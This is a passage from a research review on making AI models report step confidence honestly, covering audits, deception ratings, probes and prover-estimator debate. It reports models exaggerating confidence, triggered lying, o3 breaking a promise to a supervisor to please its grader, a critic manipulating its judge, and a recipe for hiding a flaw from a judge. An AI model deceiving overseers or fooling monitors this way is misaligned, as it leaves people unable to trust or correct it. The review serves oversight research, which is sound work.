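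Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much a user would lose from the model's false reports in the first experiment. She gains 0.25 by delegating an easy task instead of doing it herself, and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. Averaged over the user's possible beliefs, the false reports eliminated 68% of what she would have gained from delegating to honest agents. Lost information accounted for 71% of that reduction, and she couldn't recover it even if she knew exactly how often the agent lied.

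For example, suppose in a simplified case that half of the tasks are easy and the user knows that the agent reports confidence as gpt-oss-120b did. It rates 98.3% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones at 0.85, so 63.7% of the tasks it rates at 0.85 are easy. A task with that rating then succeeds with probability 0.637 × 0.85 + 0.363 × 0.15 ≈ 0.596, just under the 0.60 needed to make delegating worthwhile. The user's best choice is to do every task herself, so she loses all the benefit of the agent's help with easy ones.

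The 68% is less certain than the reporting rates. The users were mathematical models, not people, and Arghal and colleagues measured only the first round. They assumed that a strategic agent would exaggerate on every hard task in the second round, and this assumption accounts for much of the loss.

### Random audits of accepted steps

In the game, the user sees results only when she trusts the agent. Overseers who check only doubtful steps have the opposite problem, because they never score the confident ones. In the earlier example, an overseer checked only steps rated 0.9 or lower, so the model avoided all loss on a 0.7 step by rating it 0.95.

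The overseer can fix this by auditing a random sample of accepted steps at a known rate and dividing each audited score by that rate. Suppose the overseer audits 10% of steps rated above 0.9. The table shows the expected Brier loss on a step with a 0.7 chance of being valid.

| Treatment of steps rated above 0.9 | Loss for reporting 0.70 | Loss for reporting 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0.21 | 0 |
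| Audit 10%, leave scores as they are | 0.21 | 0.027 |
| Audit 10%, divide scores by 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.2725 |

If the overseer audits one step in ten at random, the expected loss is too small to deter exaggeration. Dividing the loss on each audited step by the audit rate, 0.1, makes the expected loss the same as if the overseer had checked every step. The rate can vary with the stated confidence or the kind of step, provided it is never zero and the selection doesn't depend on whether the step is right. The model must also be unable to predict which steps the overseer will audit, or it could exaggerate only on the others.

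This makes the scores noisy. A wrong step rated 0.95 has a Brier loss of 0.9025, which becomes 9.025 when the overseer happens to audit it. The lower the audit rate, the more steps it takes to get a stable average. Developers who train on these scores also can't cap them, because capping every loss at 1 lowers the expected loss for reporting 0.95 to about 0.03, and the model then gains by exaggerating again.

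An overseer who accepts most confident steps without checking them needs both random audits and Boutilier's subtraction. Audits restore the proper score on steps that nobody would otherwise check, but the model still gains B when the overseer accepts a step. Subtracting B removes that gain, but Boutilier's proof depends on someone always observing the outcome.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) explain why randomness is hard to avoid in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. They study a decision maker who asks experts about several possible actions, takes one and sees only its result. In their example, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3. The company uses a version of the Brier score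 to pay experts for improving on the current forecast of the option it chooses.

If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind. The expert had nothing to add to the wind forecast, so the payment is zero. If the expert instead claims that wind will certainly fail and tells the truth about solar, the company chooses solar. The expert then expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, but the company has made the worse investment. The expert had no stake in either technology, so the incentive to lie came only from being able to choose which forecast the company would test.

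Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is the expert's only best strategy if and only if the decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen, so the company would sometimes have to invest in the option that looks worse. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that competition can reduce this problem. With two or more forecasters whose scores add up to zero, the decision maker can randomize over only some of the actions and still give the forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about those. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists another approach, scoring forecasts against a substitute outcome that doesn't depend on the decision.

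Auditing a line of reasoning takes little time compared with what is lost by relying on a bad one, so the overseer can accept a step and still check it. Success forecasts are harder to audit, because testing the low ones means letting some tasks run that the overseer would otherwise stop. That may be fine for a web search but not for a payment or an email.

### Whether the model says what it believes or what it will defend

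Kumaran's experiments suggested that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will stand by an answer than of whether the answer is right. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had the model rate separately, after each answer, how likely the answer was to be true and how firmly it could defend it. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, read the reasoning and marked which answers were deceptive.

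The two ratings diverged when models deceived. In one test, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was prompted to give a false answer that appeared honest. On the answers marked as deceptive, its average rating was 0.07 for truth and 0.44 for defence. Adding a request for the greatest possible certainty raised the defence rating to 0.85 and slightly lowered the truth rating to 0.05. The gap appeared even without an order to lie. On DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios with conflicting motives and outside pressure, Qwen3-32B gave deceptive answers an average truth rating of 0.35, compared with 0.81 for the others.

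An overseer should therefore ask whether a step is true, not how sure the model is of it or how well the model could defend it. Readers may be swayed by how well an answer can be defended. When people compared two deceptive answers and had a preference, they chose the one with the higher defence rating as more likely to influence them in 37 of 47 cases.

Asad and colleagues also had two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, each rate its own answers again in a fresh context, without the original instructions. When the prompt hadn't asked for a lie, the models gave their deceptive answers average truth ratings between 0.16 and 0.56, and their other answers between 0.77 and 0.81.

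Training can break this signal. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's first name or an informal greeting. In the table, AUROC measures how well low truth ratings identify the deceptive or false answers.

| Model and setting | Truth rating, other answers | Truth rating, deceptive or false answers | AUROC |
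|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B on DeceptionBench | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash on DeceptionBench | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-72B trained to lie after a greeting | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B trained to lie after a woman's name | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

The last two models differ only in the trigger, so it is hard to predict when training will spoil the signal. The high rating in the last row could mean that training changed which answer the model treats as true, or only what the model reports.

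Milder training had a different effect. Asad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 unethical answers that included no confidence ratings. On two sets of questions it hadn't trained on, its defence ratings rose by about 0.10 and its truth ratings stayed the same. But neither kind of training rewarded the model for a high truth rating, so these results can't show whether it would still rate truth honestly if overseers began to rely on its ratings and it gained from their trust.

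### Probes in models trained to deceive

A model's activations might still show what it knows even when its words follow its incentives. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a finding by Anthropic from the training of Claude Opus 4.8. When the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it, a monitor that reads activations still found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled episodes.

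Detecting deception this way has proved less reliable. Asad and colleagues trained probes on activations recorded while Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B judged finished answers. The probes separated deceptive answers from others with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.98. When the researchers applied the probes given only the answers, not the reasoning, to activations recorded while the models were writing, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.69. Random directions in activation space did about as well, with one in twenty scoring above 0.73 for Qwen and 0.82 for GPT-OSS.

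The failure may come more from transferring the probe between tasks than from the activations. A model may not represent the question of whether text is deceptive in the same way when it is writing as when it has been asked to judge the text. An overseer who wants to probe steps as the model writes them should train the probe on activations from writing.

Neither of those models had been trained to deceive. Asad and colleagues cite 2026 work by Cooney, Africa and Irving, which found that lie detectors based on activations or token probabilities performed substantially worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. A probe that works on an ordinary model may therefore fail on the models where an overseer needs it most.

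Goel and colleagues' probes found planted arithmetic errors almost perfectly, but nothing had rewarded those models for hiding errors, so the result doesn't show whether probes would work as well on a model that gains from being believed. A better test would measure how well the same probe finds invalid steps before and after a model is trained with rewards for being believed. If the probe does worse after training, retraining it on labelled steps from the later model would show whether the information is gone or just represented differently. Developers should also keep the probe out of the reward, since training against it could teach the model to change its activations without improving its steps.

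### Models that follow the grader

How much a model exaggerates may depend on what it thinks its training rewards. Højmark and colleagues tested this by changing a model's beliefs about its grader, the program that scores its work in training. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and a second copy on documents stating the reverse. If the copies then differ in line with what each was taught the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

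The tests used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
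| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. Tests of coding style gave similar results. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and leadership as training went on, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. Its behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. In a separate test on gpt-oss-120b, training the model to cheat on its tests raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 points.

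None of these tests involved stated confidence, but the late version's behaviour matters for calibration. If such a model believes that its grader likes high confidence, its stated numbers may rise even if its developers didn't intend that. If it believes that the grader uses a proper score, it may be well calibrated only for that reason. Its calibration could then disappear in ordinary work, where it sees no sign of such a score and gains from being believed. Good results on a calibration test wouldn't distinguish this model from one that is honest everywhere.

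Stating the incentive in a prompt isn't a reliable way to test how it affects a model's stated confidence. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models, including GPT-5.5, that recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test and chose what the tester seemed to want. The same could happen in the Confidence Game, where the prompt spells out the payoffs. Researchers could instead use invented documents to teach one copy of a model that graders reward high confidence and another that they reward calibrated confidence, then compare the confidence each copy reports for the same steps.

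### What has to change in each method

The most direct change is to reward the confidence report separately. Developers would fix the text of a step, ask the model in another call how confident it is in that step, and train the report only with a proper scoring rule. *Rewarding Doubt*, by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, uses this approach for final answers, but its experiments did not include a bonus for having answers accepted. Because the same network writes the steps and reports confidence, learning to write persuasive steps could still affect its confidence reports.

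A different model could rate the steps, provided its reward doesn't depend on whether the overseer accepts them. This also avoids the bias toward a model's own answers that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured. The first model still gains from acceptance, though, and while it can't raise the rating directly, it can write steps that the rater will overrate.

The overseer should calibrate the confidence number on steps from the conditions where it will be used, no matter who gives it. In Arghal and colleagues' experiment, reports of 0.90 or more averaged 0.98 both with the plain request and in the game, but a calibration map fitted to the plain answers would have given probabilities about 13 points too high in the game. The steps used for fitting should come from random audits, since steps that an overseer chose to check because they looked doubtful aren't typical of the ones that passed.

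| Method | Assumption that breaks | Change needed | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper scoring rules | The model gains nothing from its report except the score | Reward the report separately, or subtract the gain from acceptance | Boutilier's proof. *Rewarding Doubt* improved calibration, but without a bonus for acceptance |
| Scoring the steps an overseer checks | The report doesn't affect whether anyone checks the step | Audit accepted steps at random and divide scores by the audit rate | Chen and colleagues' proof that every option needs some chance |
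| Verbalized confidence | The number means the chance that the step is right | Ask in a fresh context whether the step is true | Low truth ratings persisted in fresh contexts for Asad and colleagues, but failed for one model trained to lie |
| Self-rating | The rater has no stake in acceptance | Use a different model with a separate reward | Indirect: Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found higher confidence in a model's own answers |
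| Recalibration | The link between reports and accuracy stays the same | Fit the map to audited steps from the conditions of use, and refit it when the acceptance rule changes | Accuracy at the same stated confidence fell from 86.8% to 74.0% for Arghal and colleagues |
| Consistency checks | The model doesn't fit its answers to one another | Ask each question in a fresh context, and include some with known answers | Incoherence almost vanished when Andrews and Sarkar asked all their questions together |
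| Probes | The activations that track accuracy stay the same after training | Retrain the probe on labelled steps from the trained model, and keep it out of the reward | Indirect: Cooney and colleagues found that detectors got worse on models trained to lie |

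## Setting step probabilities against an opponent

Even random audits fail when the steps an overseer picks are too long or too technical for anyone to judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for such cases in 2018. One AI model defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims, and another disputes one of them. The defender then splits the disputed subclaim, and the process repeats until a subclaim is small enough for a person to judge. In a newer version, prover-estimator debate, the second model gives every subclaim a probability, and the first earns a reward for showing where a probability is wrong. The overseer has to judge only the last subclaim, and the model that gives the probabilities gets no reward for having the answer accepted.

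### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates on physics problems with people as debaters and judges. The debates suffered from the obfuscated arguments problem, meaning that dishonest debaters could often build an argument that both sides knew was flawed, although neither could say where.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that it isn't. The dishonest debater argues that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. One of these subclaims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without narrowing down the factors, and no one knows an efficient way to do that.

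A judge might learn to distrust that particular argument, so Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, choose three unrelated statements A, B and C that are each as likely to be true as false, and assert:

1. If B is true, A is true.
2. If subclaim 1 is true, A is true.
3. If C is true, then A implies F.
4. If subclaim 3 is true, then A implies F.

Subclaims 1 and 2 prove A, and subclaims 3 and 4 prove that A implies F, so all four prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of the four is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. A debater can split every subclaim again in the same way to get eight, then sixteen, still with only one false. After ten rounds of splitting in total, there are 1,024 subclaims, and a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw.

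The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest debater would say the same about a long, correct argument. For comparison, Barnes and Christiano laid out parts of two honest physics arguments. Each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

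### How the debate and its payoffs work

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, turn "each step has a small chance of being wrong" into a legitimate move. They published the protocol in June 2025 and revised it in July 2026. It runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
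2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, and for each combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A program draws a set of true and false subclaims at random from those probabilities and works out whether the original claim would then hold.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with that subclaim and its probability.
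6. After d rounds of splitting, the prover says in which direction the last probability is wrong, and a person judges the last subclaim.

The prover's payoff has three parts, and the estimator's payoff is the same number with the opposite sign:

payoff = r^(d+1) m + Σₖ r^k sₖ(zₖ − pₖ) + s₀(J − p₀)

The sum runs from k = d in the first round down to k = 1. In the first part, m is 1 if an answer drawn with the estimator's opening probability matches the prover's answer, and 0 otherwise. The middle part measures consistency between rounds, where pₖ is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, zₖ is 1 if the claim holds in the random draw and 0 if it doesn't, and sₖ is +1 if the prover's response was "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In the last part, J is the person's verdict on the final subclaim, 1 for true and 0 for false. Later rounds have more weight because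 r is less than 1.

The last part is linear in the probability, like the linear scoring rule that rewarded exaggeration, but it doesn't reward exaggeration here because the opponent chooses the sign. Suppose a subclaim has a 0.7 chance of being true. If the estimator reports 0.95, a prover who knows the true chance chooses "too high" and gains 0.25 on average. The prover gains nothing on average from either direction if the estimator reports 0.7.

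### An example with four subclaims

In a debate with one round of splitting and r = ½, the payoff is ¼m + ½s₁(z₁ − p₁) + s₀(J − p₀).

An honest prover defends a true claim with four pieces of evidence. The claim holds if at least three are sound, and all four are. A dishonest prover defends a false claim F with the four logical subclaims, which must all be true for F to hold. The table shows the prover's average payoffs.

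| Case | Probability of the claim | Probability of each subclaim | Agreement | Consistency | Verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claim, honest estimator | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| True claim, estimator doubts only the claim | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.375 |
| True claim, estimator doubts the evidence too | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| False claim, hidden flaw | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

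Unjustified doubt hurts the estimator in both middle rows. In the second row, its probabilities for the evidence contradict its probability for the claim. In the third, it stays consistent by splitting a 0.5 chance of failure evenly between two pieces of evidence, which puts each piece at 0.75. The prover then challenges either probability as too low, and the person finds that piece sound.

With the hidden flaw, the estimator knows that F is false but not which subclaim is. It reports that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This is consistent with a probability of 0 for F, so the middle part contributes 0. If the prover picks a subclaim and says "too low", it gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 once in four, so it averages zero. It would have scored 0.25 by admitting that F is false.

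### What the protocol guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general, with r set to 1/ρ, where ρ measures how delicate an argument is. In the example, ρ is 2.

Completeness guarantees honest provers a minimum average reward. A prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average if it can correctly answer every subclaim it uses and its argument is no more delicate than ρ allows. This holds whatever the estimator does and however much computing power it has. If each condition fails on a share γ of questions, the guarantee still covers at least 1 − 2γ of them.

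Soundness limits what lying can earn. For every prover there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation and holds the prover's average payoff below

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink with more computation. This holds even if the prover's arguments are delicate or contain subclaims that nobody can settle. Apart from the margin, a prover that answers 10% of questions falsely therefore loses a tenth of what it could have earned. The guarantee concerns averages, so a false answer may still do well in a particular debate.

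The estimator's probabilities only have to be indistinguishable from the truth to the prover. This means that, on average over many questions, no test the prover can run can distinguish the real answers from answers drawn at random with the estimator's probabilities. The estimator can meet this requirement without identifying which subclaims are true.

Calibration alone isn't enough against an opponent. In the hidden-flaw example, rating every subclaim at 0.75 is calibrated, because three of the four are true. But a prover that planted the flaw in subclaim 4 can pick another subclaim, say "too low" and earn 0.25 every time, as much as an honest prover. The estimator therefore has to discriminate as well as the prover can, though it can ignore differences the prover can't see. For example, suppose half the subclaims are right 95% of the time and the other half 55% of the time, but telling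 them apart requires factoring numbers too large for the prover. The estimator can then rate them all at 0.75 without losing anything.

### Why some correct arguments lose

An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. Stability requires ρ to be small. In the example with four pieces of evidence, lowering each probability from 1 to 0.75 lowered the conclusion's probability from 1 to 0.5, so ρ = 0.5/0.25 = 2.

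Suppose an honest prover has a correct argument with twenty steps, all of which must hold. The estimator can give the conclusion a probability of 0 and each step 0.95, which is consistent if exactly one step is wrong. When the person confirms a step, the prover earns only 0.05. The estimator would have lost 0.25 by accepting the argument, so it does better by doubting it. The person sees a single step that turns out to be fine, much as they would with an obfuscated argument. Setting r to match this argument's ρ of 20 would restore the guarantee but reduce the honest prover's guaranteed payoff from 0.25 to 1/400.

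The protocol therefore errs on the side of rejecting correct answers. This seriously limits its use on the kind of reasoning that most experiments on step confidence have studied, where one wrong line can invalidate a whole derivation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many imprecise pieces of evidence. A prover can also look for a different argument, since it needs only one stable argument for each answer.

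The main theorem in the 2025 version contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Chen, Li and Xun, who have since joined as authors, found and fixed it. The original definition limited changes in each subclaim's conditional probability, its probability given the answers to earlier subclaims. The corrected definition limits changes in each subclaim's marginal probability, its overall chance of being true.

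The difference matters when errors occur together. Suppose a conclusion needs a majority of 101 pieces of evidence, all of them sound. If an estimator independently gives each piece a 5% chance of failing, the chance that a majority fails is practically zero. If it instead gives a 10% chance that 51 pieces, chosen at random, fail together, each piece still has a marginal probability of about 95%, but the conclusion now has a 10% chance of failing. The original definition excluded such linked doubts because the conditional probabilities change sharply once several pieces have failed. Under the corrected definition, this argument has a ρ of about 2, and ρ is at least 1 for any conclusion that depends on its subclaims. Small doubts can therefore grow with each round of splitting, and the guaranteed reward for honesty shrinks. With ρ = 2, it falls from 1/4 after one round to 1/64 after five.

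### A later protocol without probabilities

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Brown-Cohen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of arguments without asking for any probabilities. The first debater, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second, Bob, calculates how delicate the argument is, and Alice loses at once if the result exceeds the limit. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, using weights calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

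In their example, a claim is true if most published papers on a topic are correct and support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. A paper drawn at random from those she counted therefore has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of being one of these errors. If she had said that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and Bob would win by pointing this out.

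After d rounds, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the guarantee against lying in prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Bob's strategy also doesn't depend on Alice's, while the estimator in prover-estimator debate has to adapt to a particular prover, which Li and colleagues consider much harder to achieve in training.

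They also prove that any protocol that can learn about human judgement only by asking people questions needs on the order of ρ^d questions to catch a flaw in an argument this delicate. The stability condition therefore reflects a limit on all such protocols, not just a defect of one design. Barnes and Christiano suspected this in 2020, when they wrote that one can trust only arguments in which a random search would find any flaw. Step probabilities could still reduce the number of checks when a model has some idea where the errors are, but the theory does not guarantee a reduction in the worst case.

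### How far the players can be trusted

The final reward depends on a person's verdict, so errors in human judgement affect every step above it. Suppose people accept a certain kind of false subclaim 90% of the time. An estimator that correctly rates such a subclaim at 0.1 loses 0.8 on average when the prover says "too low". It does best by reporting 0.9, the probability that people will accept the subclaim. A prover that writes the subclaims and chooses where to go next can steer the debate toward those that people misjudge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem.

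The estimator in the proof is also idealised. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct it by starting with equal probabilities, then repeatedly looking for a test that separates them from the truth and correcting them. Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not that training will find one. The size limit grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split, a factor of 4,096 for four subclaims and about 10¹⁸ for twenty.

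The estimator in the proof can also consult the prover's own strategy any number of times, which lets it match a prover that can locate a flaw. Two separately trained models might not have this access, while two copies of one model could cooperate to fool the judge instead of competing.

### Tests with trained models

Only one published experiment seems to have trained language models on this protocol. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. They trained the estimator on the Brier score after every batch of debates and the prover by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge.

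Neither player learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without clearly improving, and the 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The corresponding prover hardly changed from the original model, and its average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter models, the subclaims drifted away from the question and the estimator's probabilities were all near 0.5.

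Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives are structurally mismatched with what reinforcement learning can achieve. Their results don't establish this, because models that can't split a claim coherently would fail under almost any reward. They also write in the abstract that agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed. The judge models labelled the subclaims used to train the estimator, but the protocol is meant for cases where such labels are unavailable. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they used small models and shallow debates and had no test with hidden flaws. There is still no experimental evidence on whether the protocol stops obfuscated arguments.

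Experiments on simpler forms of debate are more encouraging, though they involve neither subclaims nor step probabilities. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to fool it, and accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. When the model also played a critic that attacked each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%.

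The critic was limited to 150 words. Without a limit, it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long critiques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post of the same title that even with the limit, the critic wrote in capitals and told the judge that flaws were catastrophic and irrefutable. A prover that writes the subclaims can use such rhetoric too, but an estimator that can only state numbers cannot.

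Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate helped a judge more than a single adviser did only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated debate training by sampling many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally led to more accurate solutions, but selecting stronger critiques made no clear difference. The group next plans to study debates that split problems into subclaims.

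A direct test of prover-estimator debate would need models that can write coherent subclaims, and false answers whose flaws neither player can locate. Researchers could build the false answers from Barnes and Christiano's logical recipe, using statements whose truth the researchers know but the models can't work out. They could then compare the prover's average payoff for these answers with its payoff for true answers that rest on stable arguments. If training has produced a good estimator, the prover's average payoff for the false answers should be close to zero.
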